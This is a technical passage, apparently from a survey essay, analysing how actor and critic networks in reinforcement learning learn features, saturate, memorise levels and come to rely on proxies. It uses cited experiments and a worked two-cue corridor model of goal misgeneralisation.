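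| Probability of the better action | Visits without the key | Value with the key | Value without it | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.092 |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.038 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.0006 |

The incentive to represent the key falls by a factor of about 150, although the policy at 0.8 is still far from deterministic and the key causes the reward throughout. A critic that learned about the key early may retain what it learned, but late training provides little signal for learning about it.

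Arriving without the key has a strong effect on the agent when it happens. Suau proves that the advantage of a state-action pair contains the factor 1 − P, where P is the pair's probability given what the representation retains. As the policy improves from 0.5 to 0.9, the advantage of moving right with the key falls from 0.305 to 0.006, and without the key it goes from −0.695 to −0.994. A critic's error on full returns is the same quantity, so rare cases also affect the critic strongly, but they are too rare to matter much on average.

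PPO agents trained with unnormalised advantages generalised well in Suau's three small environments, but those trained with raw action values did not. Normalising the advantages removed the benefit in Key2Door. Normalisation can therefore strengthen a saturated actor's reliance on habits even as it speeds up learning. Suau chose environments known to produce policy confounding and draws no conclusion about more complex ones.

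### Recognising the level

Even in states that the policy visits often, greater accuracy can come from the wrong features. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both begin with essentially the same scene, apart from the background, and in both the right action is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. The reward for finishing is 10, so with γ = 0.999 the opening values are

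$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

A critic that can't distinguish the two openings does best by predicting 9.64 for both, and is wrong by about 0.13 each time. It can remove this error by learning that a black background goes with a short level and a blue one with a long level. The colour has no effect on the reward, and the association is useless in a new level. More generally, Garcin and colleagues point out that a state's value is more level-specific than its best action, because the value depends on all the states still to come.

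Trained critics seem to recognise levels. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value at the start of the shorter of two Ninja levels. Its predictions rose almost linearly over an episode, as the true values do, although a single frame doesn't show how many steps remain. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend in its predictions. It predicted values less accurately but played better on new levels.

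Unlike the values, the true advantages of doing nothing were about the same in the two openings, and so were the agent's estimates of them. Raileanu and Fergus also trained an agent with separate networks, whose actor network also predicted advantages. Those predictions had no clear trend over an episode, while the separate critic's values still rose almost linearly. The critic therefore doesn't need to share a trunk with the actor to recognize levels.

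Another test changed only the backgrounds of 1,000 observations. The values predicted by PPO shifted more than the advantages predicted by the separate design, but values are larger numbers than advantages, so scale may explain part of this difference. The policies did not differ significantly in how much they changed.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels ended with a higher value loss and did better on unseen levels, as expected if memorisation accounts for much of the critic's accuracy on small training sets. But the number of levels affects both measures, so the correlation alone doesn't show that an accurate critic harms generalisation. Raileanu and Fergus also didn't track how the critic changed after the policy settled, so their results show which features it uses by the end of training but not when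 it learned them.

### Slowing the critic down

If critics memorise, restraining them might help. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Moon, Lee and Song, tests this on Procgen. It measures memorisation by stiffness, the cosine similarity between the critic's gradients for two different states. Low stiffness means learning the value of one state barely improves, or even worsens, the prediction for another. As the number of training levels increased from 1 to 200, stiffness fell in most games.

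This doesn't necessarily contradict Raileanu and Fergus, who found less memorisation with more levels, because their comparison begins at 200. With a fixed amount of experience, training on 200 levels instead of one leaves fewer samples per level. The critic can probably still memorise all 200 levels, but apparently not 10,000. Stiffness is also an indirect measure, because it would fall even for an ideal critic if similar scenes in different levels really had different values.

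Moon and colleagues started from phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that has separate networks and also periodically trains the actor's features to predict value. Simple restraints on the critic, such as a penalty on large predictions, raised scores by about 10 points on a scale where PPO scores 100. With these restraints, however, the critic's predictions were still too low at the end of training.

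Their main method is to delay the critic. It uses a shared network and holds the critic's predictions nearly constant during 32 rounds of actor updates, then trains the critic on the data from all of them. The predictions lagged behind the true values early on but caught up in most games. Stiffness was higher than with PPG in 12 of the 16 games, and average scores improved:

| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels |
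|---|---|---|
| PPG | 136.7 | 160.3 |
| Delayed critic for features, fast critic for advantages | 147.5 | 174.4 |
| Delayed critic for both | 152.7 | 184.5 |

The middle row suggests that more than half of the gain on unseen levels came from better features rather than better advantages. The delay applied throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate what a critic learns after the actor has settled. It does show that a critic can learn accurate values in different ways, which affect generalisation differently.

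*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) recommends the opposite schedule, delaying the actor until the critic's error is small. Its method is for actors that follow the gradient of a learned critic, where errors in the critic directly distort the actor's updates. Delaying the critic, by contrast, is meant for training on many levels, where the risk is memorisation.

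Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *WCM*, used reinforcement learning to improve models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. With a standard critic, success in unfamiliar situations rose and then fell as training went on. When they replaced the critic's prediction with zero everywhere, the robot did better in unfamiliar situations when compared at the same level of success in familiar ones. They conclude that the overfitting seen late in training may be linked to the critic.

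They also describe a critic that had learned to use a low gripper as a proxy for success, because in tasks with cloth and other soft objects the gripper had to come down to the table to grasp anything. A critic that received only single frames couldn't distinguish a useful descent from a collision, and the robots trained with it tended to push the gripper into the table until the motors stalled. A critic that received several past frames and also learned to predict the next state gave lower values to collisions, and the robots moved more smoothly. This comparison changed both the history and the training objective, so either could account for the improvement.

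Language-model critics also lose accuracy when the data changes. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a standard critic became less reliable as the actor moved away from its initial policy. A generative critic was only modestly more accurate on familiar problems, but its squared error was less than half the standard critic's on AIME24, a set of competition problems further from the training data.

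### A critic that reverses the order of actions

Training with a critic can work worse than training without one. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in five auctions in a row against a rival that always bids 5. A winning bidder pays its bid at once but receives the value of its winnings, 10 per auction in their diagnostic example, only at the end. The ideal policy bids just above 5 and earns close to 25. The actor draws its bids from a normal distribution, and the critic learns from one-step targets.

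At one learning rate, all three runs of the actor-critic agent improved substantially and then collapsed to a reward near zero. Kumar and colleagues examined one of these runs shortly before it collapsed. They chose a state where the agent had already won one auction and had two left, and compared the critic's implied action values with reference values from simulations of the same policy.

| Current bid | Reference value | Value implied by the critic |
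|---|---|---|
| Just below 5 (loses) | about 10 | about 0 |
| Just above 5 (wins) | about 15 | about −5 |

The critic predicted almost no future reward whether the agent won or lost. The only difference was the immediate payment, so the critic valued losing more than winning. An actor that follows this signal lowers its bids, and smaller update steps only slow the decline.

The reference values also suggest that the critic's error may be partly a result of the collapse, even if it also helped to complete the collapse. After a loss, the expected future reward was 10.013, of which 10 was for the auction that the agent had already won, so the last auction added only 0.013 on average. A win with a bid just above 5 adds almost 5, so the policy was winning that auction only about 0.3% of the time. If it bid as low elsewhere, most of its episodes contained no wins, and a prediction of zero was correct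 for the states it usually visited. The critic would then be wrong mainly in states that had become rare.

The diagnostic covers one state at one checkpoint of one run, which repeated an earlier run but did not replay it exactly. A comparison with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that uses full returns, gives broader evidence that the critic contributed. With limited step sizes and a smoother output function, REINFORCE collapsed in none of 18 runs, half of which used a learned baseline. The actor-critic agent collapsed in five of nine runs. Since a learned baseline is a value function, the problem seems to come from using inaccurate predictions in place of future rewards rather than from learning values.

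### Which late learning could favour the rewarded goal

The critic's squared-error loss favours a feature only if it improves predictions in states that the settled policy still visits. If the proxy and the reward always coincide in those states, both predict the return equally well, and further training will not teach the critic to distinguish them.

The reward and the proxy can differ slightly without ever requiring different actions. Suppose the agent reaches the reward three steps before the proxy in some episodes and at the same moment in others. The same actions are right in both kinds of episode, so the actor doesn't need to distinguish them. For a reward of 10 and γ = 0.999, however, the critic's target differs by about 0.03 between them. A critic that tracks only the proxy keeps making this error until it learns to use the position of the reward. This late learning could bring the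 critic closer to tracking the rewarded goal.

Even then, the critic can reduce its loss more easily by recognising the level. The difference in length between the two Ninja levels is worth 0.25, about eight times as much, and a critic that recognises each level can predict both effects without representing the reward's position. The critic is therefore more likely to learn about the reward when there are too many levels to memorise and the distance to the reward varies within each level.

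Conflict states offer a stronger contrast if the agent still visits them. When the agent reaches the proxy and gets nothing, the critic learns that the proxy alone is worth little. To learn that the reward is valuable without the proxy, the critic needs episodes in which the agent collects the reward anyway, by accident or through exploration. The critic can also lower its loss by correcting an error shared by all states, memorising level lengths or following small changes in the policy, but none of these provides that information.

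## Whether the actor's features freeze

An actor's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on its features. If those features freeze once the policy settles, the actor keeps whatever helped it choose actions early in training, including any proxies. If they keep changing, late training might replace a proxy with a feature that tracks the rewarded goal more closely, or might damage what the actor has learned.

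### The gradient one layer further back

Suppose that the actor's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, $z_a = w_a \cdot f(s)$. Here f(s) is the list of features in state s, and $w_a$ is the list of weights for action a. A change in a feature changes each logit in proportion to its weight, so the gradient that reaches the features is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f(s)} = \frac{d(s)}{1-\gamma}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\,w_a$$

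Each term in the feature gradient contains the same product of probability and advantage as the logit gradient. With two actions, the sum is p(1 − p)D(w₁ − w₂), which shrinks as the policy becomes certain. This gradient always lies along w₁ − w₂, so it can only push the features towards values that favour one action or the other.

Growth in the output weights offsets the fading only slightly. Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.999, the logit difference rises from 2.2 to 6.9. Even if the weights account for the whole increase, they only roughly triple, while p(1 − p) shrinks by a factor of 90, so the pull on the features still falls by a factor of almost 30.

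Advantages vanish state by state. All states share the network's parameters, so updates from states where the policy is still uncertain can change the actor's features for states where the policy has long been certain.

### What can still move the features

Sampling noise in the actor's updates fades more slowly than the average update, so the actor's features can keep drifting after the average is almost zero. This drift is not directed towards the rewarded goal.

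Weight decay shrinks parameters that no gradient maintains, so it can erode features the actor doesn't use. Auxiliary losses, such as predicting the next observation, train the features directly, and their gradients need not shrink as the policy's entropy falls. An entropy bonus has a limited effect, because the average gradient on the features is again zero once the policy settles where the bonus and the reward balance.

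If the actor and critic share a trunk, the critic's loss also changes the features. When the critic predicts v · f(s) and its target is higher by e, its loss pulls the features by e·v, assuming the common coefficient of 0.5 on the squared error. For an error of 0.1, an action gap of 1 and p = 0.999, this pull is about 100 times as strong as the actor's, if the two heads have weights of similar size. The critic's loss then drives most of the change in the trunk's features, and only the policy head can lag behind. The trunk may learn to represent the position of the reward while the policy head gives that feature no weight.

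The policy can change even when its head does not, because a shift Δf in the features changes the logit difference by (w₁ − w₂) · Δf. If the shift makes the right action less probable in a training state, the actor's gradient there grows and counteracts it. States outside training provide no such gradient, so the critic's late learning could change the actor's behaviour there without affecting its training performance. This follows from the algebra, but the size of the effect in real agents is an empirical question.

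### Do early correlates persist?

A proxy that the actor learns early will persist if the actor neither unlearns it nor learns a better feature afterwards. Gradient starvation, a mechanism described in research on classifiers, could explain why the actor doesn't learn a better feature.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In one experiment, the brightness of modified photographs revealed whether they showed a cat or a dog. The photographs still contained whiskers and body shapes, but a network trained on them did not learn these rarer features.

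*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently using one feature, that example contributes little gradient, so other features in it get little training. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features in the training data, and let z₂\* be how strongly the trained network responds to the weaker one. For a network that is approximately linear in its parameters, with two classes, a small overlap between the features across examples and s₁ > s₂, the paper proves that

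$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening the dominant feature weakens the final response to the other one. The theorem describes the end point of training with weight decay, so training longer does not remove the effect. In a small two-dimensional example, shifting the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes made a network ignore one of the two axes. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

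A test with coloured digits illustrates the consequences. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A standard network reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test. A penalty on large logits, which keeps the network from becoming very confident, changed these figures to 70.0% and 68.4%. On blank coloured images both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour, but the penalised network had also learned the shapes. (The experimenters used the test set to tune all methods, which makes this evidence about the mechanism rather than a fair measure of performance.)

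The penalised network still had the colour proxy, but it did better because it also had a second feature that could outweigh colour. An actor might likewise improve off-distribution while keeping the correlate it learned early, provided that something trains an alternative feature.

Starvation slows learning but doesn't stop it completely. When a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, a linear classifier's weights keep growing roughly like log t, where t is the number of updates, and its boundary turns towards the one with the widest margin between the classes. By a standard result, the remaining error in the boundary's direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving the error left after 1,000 updates takes about a million updates in total. The widest margin among a network's features can also coincide with a narrow margin among its inputs, as *Gradient Starvation* points out, so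 this slow turning doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust.

### From classifiers to actors

Both effects should carry over to a softmax actor that is nearly certain of the right action. Cross-entropy weights an example by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The policy gradient weights a state by p(1 − p)D, where p is now the probability of the right action. When p is close to 1 and D = 1, the two weights are almost equal.

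They differ greatly when the learner is confidently wrong. Suppose a proxy and the rewarded goal agree in 99% of training cases. In those cases, the learner already chooses correctly with probability 0.999 because of the proxy. In the remaining 1%, the proxy is absent or points to the wrong choice. The table shows how much each kind of case contributes to learning the goal, with D = 1.

| Kind of case | Share | Probability of the correct choice | Classifier | Actor |
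|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and goal agree | 99% | 0.999 | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Proxy absent | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Proxy and goal conflict | 1% | 0.001 | 0.00999 | 0.00001 |

The rare conflicts contribute ten times as much as all the ordinary cases together for a classifier, but only about a hundredth as much for an actor. States without the proxy remain useful to both, because the policy is undecided there. An actor's early correlate is therefore most secure when the proxy is present in every training state, or so dominant that the actor is already certain wherever the two conflict.

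Unlike a classifier, an actor also has to try a rare action to find out that it is better, and it stops visiting some states as its policy settles. Each state's weight in the actor's training also depends on its action gap, so features that matter only for low-stakes choices get little training from the start. So far, starvation in actors is a prediction from the mathematics they share with classifiers. Testing it would require tracking an actor's features through training.

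### The lasting effect of early experience

Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that early training has lasting effects. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Nikishin and colleagues on primacy bias, the tendency of agents to overfit their early experience at the expense of later learning. In algorithms that reuse stored experience, such as DQN and soft actor-critic, more updates per step of new experience degrade the features and eventually the performance, which is often attributed to overfitting to previous experience. These algorithms learn action values, so the bias isn't limited to actors.

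In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) imitated the changing data of reinforcement learning in an image-classification task. They trained three networks on altered data for 1,000 passes. The first started with a small part of the data and gradually received the rest. The second started with wrong labels, which they gradually corrected. The third had wrong labels that changed at every pass, and they gradually replaced these with correct ones. All three networks then trained for 1,500 passes on the complete, correct data. Their training accuracy recovered almost completely, but their test accuracy remained considerably lower than that of a network trained on correct data throughout.

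The networks could evidently still change their answers on the training images, so a lack of gradient can't fully explain the damage. Igl and colleagues propose that later learning builds on "legacy features" left over from earlier data. They also found that PPO generalised better when they periodically relearned the policy and value function in a fresh network, which suggests a similar effect in agents.

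Early features can thus persist even while a network is still learning. But a critic has the same problem, since its targets change whenever the policy does. Primacy bias and legacy features make it more plausible that an actor keeps an early proxy, but they are no reason to expect its critic to replace it.

### What the features contain at the end of training

Garcin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of actor and critic features. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, with 200 levels per game and 25 million steps, using either a shared trunk or separate networks. After training, they measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how these measurements changed for PPO when they separated the networks.

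| Information in the features | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Which observations follow each other | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues give a hypothetical example that helps explain the pattern. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for each decision, and these contain no information about the next part. An ideal critic must track how many parts are left, because that determines the future reward. It doesn't need to represent whether the current part is defective, so its most compressed features would be useless for acting. A trunk of limited size may therefore be unable to provide good features for both.

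The increase in the actor's information about value is surprising because its network no longer received any gradient from the value loss. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on the critic's advantages might cause the actor's network to extract the same information as the critic, or it might lead the agent to situations whose observations contain more information about value.

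The actor's features retained 89.3% of the available value information with a shared trunk and 90.1% with separate networks, a difference well within the margin of error. But the observations themselves had become more informative. The researchers conclude that the critic influenced which data the policy collected and that its knowledge did not pass to the actor's features through the advantages, at least in PPO.

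The test is limited because retention was already near 90%, which left little room for an increase. One result for level identity also points the other way. When the separate critic had an additional objective that arranges its features by differences in value, the share of level information in the actor's features rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, although the observations contained about as much level information as before. Advantages may therefore transmit some effects of how the critic arranges its features, even if they don't transmit its information about value.

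None of these figures shows when the features formed. The 20% decrease compares a separate actor with a shared trunk at the end of training, so it is evidence of specialisation and could arise whether or not the actor's features froze. Detecting freezing would require saving the network when the policy settles and comparing its features with those at the end of training, preferably state by state.

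### Can policy gradients train good features on their own?

When the actor and critic are separate networks with no auxiliary losses, only the actor's own gradient trains its features on the task. Researchers have reported opposite results on whether this gradient is enough.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, compared PPO with shared and separate networks on Procgen and concluded that sharing was critical there. They note that sharing often matters less when observations have few dimensions. Raileanu and Fergus describe the separate version's training performance as drastically worse, with no sign of progress on many games. They attribute this to sparse and noisy policy gradients, which leave the actor dependent on the value loss for useful features. In their own design, the actor's network predicts advantages instead of values. This signal becomes less useful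 late in training, because the true advantage of nearly every action that a saturated policy takes is close to zero.

Garcin and colleagues found the reverse on the same games. Separate networks improved PPO's scores on both training and unseen levels, and did better than even a shared network with four times as many parameters. Adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference.

Differences in how much training the actor and critic received may explain much of the conflict. In each round, Garcin and colleagues trained the separate actor for one pass over the data, the separate critic for nine, and the shared network for three. Cobbe and colleagues found that a single pass was close to optimal for the actor in their phasic algorithm, and they infer that ordinary PPO does badly with few passes because its critic has had too little training. An actor with a separate network might therefore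 fail because its advantages are poor, even though policy gradients could train its features well. The two comparisons also differ in their code and in length (100 million and 25 million steps), so this explanation is likely but not established.

The policy gradient is noisier than the value gradient. Aitchison and Sweetser (2022), in *DNA*, measured the ratio of noise to signal in both gradients on three Atari games. At the end of training it was 220.5 for the policy and 17.5 for the value function, so the signal equals the noise only after averaging about 49,000 samples for the policy and 300 for the value function. They therefore recommend separate networks for the actor and critic, followed by a step that transfers the critic's knowledge to the actor.

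The policy's noise ratio fell by about half over training, but the calculations for a saturating policy predict a rise. One possible reason for the difference is that these agents trained with an entropy bonus. Another is that the measurement averages over all states. States where the policy was still undecided supply most of the gradient, so they may have hidden what happened in states where it had settled.

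Noisy gradients can still train usable features. Moalla and colleagues used separate actor and critic networks for most of their experiments, and their PPO agents learned to play Atari games from pixels. Their main finding is about how the features changed afterwards.

### Decay instead of freezing

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They tracked feature rank, which they define as the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. They also tested plasticity, the ability to keep learning, by training saved networks for a fixed number of updates to imitate a randomly initialised one.

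The inputs to the actor's last hidden layer grew steadily in every task. The actor's feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot settings (each robot with two types of network), and the actor became worse at fitting new targets. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the robots. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier.

In the collapsed policies, nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer had stopped responding to the input, and the actor produced the same almost uniform probabilities in every state. Its gradient was weak because it could no longer distinguish states. The policies' high entropy rules out saturation, in which the gradient is weak because the policy is nearly deterministic.

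In the game Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the actor collapsed. In most tasks, the critic's features deteriorated only after the policy had failed and rewards had become scarce. In Gravitar, where rewards are sparse from the start, the critic's rank collapsed first. Sharing a trunk between the actor and critic so helped in two games with frequent rewards but made the actor's features worse in Gravitar. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when Moalla and colleagues hid 90% of the rewards.

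PPO's clipping offered little protection because it doesn't control how an update for one state affects the others. As the feature rank falls, the features of different states become more nearly parallel, so an update for one state changes the policy more in the others. In a toy example with a single working neuron, the updates for each of two states pushed the other's probabilities past the clipping limit.

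The most consistent remedy was a penalty on changes to the inputs of the actor's hidden layers within each round. It raised the feature rank and prevented collapse in Phoenix and one other game. Slowing the features down would be unlikely to help if they had frozen, so the problem in these runs was uncontrolled change.

In actors with continuous actions, the features can instead receive larger and noisier gradients as the policy narrows. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies PPO with Gaussian policies and proves, under mild conditions, that the average length of a sampled gradient grows at least as fast as 1/s as the spread s shrinks. The curvature of the loss grows like 1/s², so a learning rate that was safe for a wide policy can become far too large for a narrow one. In a test on a simulated robot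 arm, with the spread reset every 500 rounds, the fitted exponents were slightly above 1 for the gradient and about 2 for the curvature.

Grieco and colleagues then trained a four-legged robot on ground whose friction changed every two million steps. Standard PPO collapsed, but a version with weight decay and a modified optimizer did not, and it also kept a wider spread. When they made standard PPO's spread follow the same schedule, it performed equally well without the other changes. Reducing the learning rate in proportion to s² also prevented the collapse, so smaller steps protected what the policy had learned. They did not restore its ability to adapt, since rewards stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

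In a final experiment, they locked one joint of a robot arm after training and let the policy adapt. Resetting the policy's spread to its initial value made adaptation much faster in simulation. On a real arm, with one policy per method and 50 target positions, the reset policy averaged 0.045, and policies without a reset scored about −0.01. The narrow policies had trouble adapting even though their gradients had not vanished, so a large gradient does not guarantee that an actor can still learn something new.

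## How the asymmetry could produce disagreement, in a worked example

A model with two inputs is small enough to solve and shows when a fading signal can leave actor and critic with different goals. An agent in a corridor makes one move, left or right. It receives two cues, w and c. The cue w is +1 if the end wall is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and c gives the same information about a coin. Moving towards the coin earns 1 and moving away earns 0, so the action gap is 1. In training the coin is always beside the wall, so w and c are always equal.

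The wall is large and the coin is small. The model expresses this by giving the cues strengths of 3 and 1 in the actor's input. The actor moves right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = 3\theta_w\,w + \theta_c\,c$$

and both weights, θ_w and θ_c, start at zero.

### The split between wall and coin

Let p be the probability of the correct move. The softmax gradient for each weight is p(1 − p) times the strength of its input, so θ_w grows at the rate 3p(1 − p) and θ_c at the rate p(1 − p). The wall's weight grows three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large, so the wall always contributes nine times as much to x as the coin does.

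| p in training states | Time | Wall's contribution | Coin's contribution | Probability of heading for the wall in a conflict | Logit gradient in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.98 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 4.14 | 0.46 | 0.975 | 0.024 |
| 0.999 | 101 | 6.22 | 0.69 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 0.9999 | 1,002 | 8.29 | 0.92 | 0.9994 | 0.0006 |

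The last two columns describe conflict states, in which the wall and the coin lie in opposite directions. At p = 0.999 the wall outweighs the coin by 6.2 to 0.7, so the agent would still head for the wall with probability 0.996.

Further training on the same data can't change the ratio. The inputs in every training state are either 3 and 1 or −3 and −1, so every update changes the weights in the proportion 3 to 1, even if the advantage estimate behind it is badly wrong. The natural gradient would change the weights in the same proportion but reach certainty sooner. Adam does change the ratio, because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Both weights then grow equally, so the contributions are 3 to 1, and at p = 0.999 the agent still goes to the wall in 97% of conflicts.

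The actor relies mostly on the proxy, the wall, because the data are ambiguous and the wall is the stronger cue, not because of saturation. The split is already 9 to 1 at p = 0.6, when the actor's gradient is close to its maximum. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines such ambiguity as two objectives having the same optimal policies under every training distribution. Its lemma states that training may then produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. The lemma leaves open which objective the agent will learn. In the two-cue model, that depends on the relative strengths of the cues.

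A cue's strength matters much less when the data show how reliable each cue is. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built classification tasks from two features whose reliability and ease of extraction they could set separately. The features were noisy and sometimes pointed to different labels. Linear networks relied on the easier feature only slightly more than an optimal classifier would.

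*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the closest experimental counterpart. Brown and Young trained PPO agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, in one or two stages of 3 million steps each, and then let the agents choose between pairs of other objects. The choices were fairly coherent, in that one score per object predicted which of two the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. To predict these preferences from the training history, Brown and Young simulated a small logistic model with an entropy bonus, whose gradient has the same p(1 − p) factor. In its simplest form, the model also divides the learned value between features in proportion to their squared strengths.

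Their agents also kept valuing features from the first stage, and a feature that was new in the second stage gained less value if the goal already had a familiar one. Psychologists call this blocking, and it also occurs in the two-cue model. If the actor trains with the wall cue alone until p = 0.999, and then with both cues until p = 0.9999, the coin's contribution ends at 0.23, compared with 0.92 if both cues are present throughout. Here saturation does affect which cue the actor relies on, because the cues are introduced at different times. However, the effect of order in the real agents was modest, and a version of Brown and Young's model that ignored the order of the stages fitted almost as well.

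### Conflict states that arrive late

Suppose conflict states enter training once the actor has reached p = 0.999. The agent heads for the wall and receives no reward, but the logit gradient in these states is only about 0.004. For an undecided actor, the gradient would be 0.25, about 63 times as large.

If half of all states are conflicts from then on, the exact gradient needs about 62 time units to bring the actor to even odds in those states. If half of the states had been conflicts from the beginning, the wall cue would have carried no information. The actor would never have favoured the wall, and would have chosen the coin with probability 0.9 after 13 units. Training longer on ambiguous data lengthens the delay. If the actor reaches 0.9999 before conflicts appear, the return to even odds takes about 360 units.

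Rare conflicts have a stranger effect, because at first the actor gets worse at them. An ordinary state adds nine parts to the wall's contribution for every one it adds to the coin's, so the wall's lead grows by eight. A conflict state takes nine parts from the wall and gives one to the coin, which cuts the lead by ten. If conflicts make up 1% of the data, the two rates at p = 0.999 are

$$8 \times 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.008 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.01 \times 0.004 = 0.0004$$

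The ordinary states outweigh the conflicts by a factor of 20. At this level of certainty, conflicts must make up about 17% of the data for the wall's lead to start shrinking immediately. At 1%, the lead keeps growing for about four million time units, until the coin's contribution, which grows in both kinds of state, is large enough to reverse the trend. Including the same 1% of conflicts from the start would hardly help.

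Trained networks do better than the model predicts. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents given standard training pursued the proxy unless levels that distinguished it from the rewarded goal made up at least about 10% of the data in two environments, or about 1% in a third. Training for much longer helped slightly in the third. The model's times are therefore too pessimistic for real agents, but their behavior does depend on how common conflicts are.

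Garg and colleagues tested a late change in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. After their actor-critic agent had learned the task for 100,000 steps, they swapped the left and right actions. With the step sizes that had worked best before the swap, the ordinary agent failed to recover in the remaining 100,000 steps. An entropy bonus didn't seem to help. Because the swap affected every state at once, this failure shows the effect of saturation separately from that of rarity.

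### The critic's response to the same states

The critic initially predicts a value close to 1 for the conflict states, because they resemble states in which the agent always succeeded. Their true value under the current policy is 0.004. Suppose the critic distinguishes conflicts from ordinary states and stores a separate value for them. Its initial error of almost 1 is then about 250 times the actor's gradient. If half of the states are conflicts, the error falls to a hundredth of its initial size in about 9 time units, while the agent still heads for the wall more than 99% of the time.

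The critic has now correctly learned that conflict states are bad for this policy. To learn the coin's value, it needs visits in which the agent reaches the coin, and these occur only about once in 250. If the coin is two steps away and the actor is equally certain at each step, the agent walks straight to it about once in 63,000 visits.

The critic's quick correction also makes the actor's late learning less reliable, though no slower on average, because it changes which visits the signal comes from. Before the correction, a move to the wall returns 0 against a prediction of 1, so the estimated advantage is −1 and each such move pushes the logit by 0.004 towards the coin. Afterwards the same move pushes it by only 0.00002, and nearly all of the signal comes from the rare visits that reach the coin, each of which pushes the logit by about 0.99. The average push per visit is 0.004 in both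 cases, but after the correction a batch of 100 visits has a 67% chance of containing none that reach the coin.

Garg and colleagues propose an update that makes use of the period before the critic's estimates adjust. It changes the chosen action's logit by the full estimated advantage, without the factor that shrinks as the action becomes certain. When the actions were swapped in MountainCar, the critic's estimate of the return was still about −200, but the agent received much less. The resulting negative advantages pushed the policy back towards uniform, and it recovered.

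### A place and a direction

So far the critic has had to predict only success or failure. With discounting, its predictions must also depend on distance, as in the five-cell world, while the actor needs only a constant preference for one direction. Suppose the wall is always to the right, one to five steps away, with the coin beside it, and γ = 0.9. The values then range from 1 down to 0.66. A critic that ignored distance would predict 0.82 everywhere and typically be off by about 0.12.

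Actor and critic could then disagree if the agent were able to walk through the wall. The actor would keep going right, while a critic that had learned "nearness to the wall" would predict less and less value. Langosco and colleagues observed this pattern in CoinRun, but the targets don't guarantee it. A critic that fitted a straight line to the agent's position would predict 1.16 one step past the wall, which is more than any possible return, and would agree with the actor about going right. Learning distance helps the critic fit graded targets, but the network's features determine how its predictions extend beyond the training states.

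This difference between place and direction can arise without saturation, because the actor and critic have different tasks from the first update. The critic's late learning matters when the coin lies a little before the wall in some levels. The actor's split then stays at 9 to 1 because the correct move is the same in every level, even though the critic's targets differ.

Let the critic be linear, with one input for nearness to the wall and one for nearness to the coin. They have strengths of 3 and 1, the same spread apart from that, and a correlation of 0.999. The target depends on the coin alone. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard result for such cases: under squared error, each independent combination of inputs has an error that decays exponentially, and stronger combinations decay faster. Here the combination that the two inputs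 share has a rate of about 10, and the one that separates them has a rate of 0.0018. After a brief first phase, the shares of the critic's prediction are

$$\text{wall: } 0.9\,e^{-0.0018\,t} \qquad \text{coin: } 1 - 0.9\,e^{-0.0018\,t}$$

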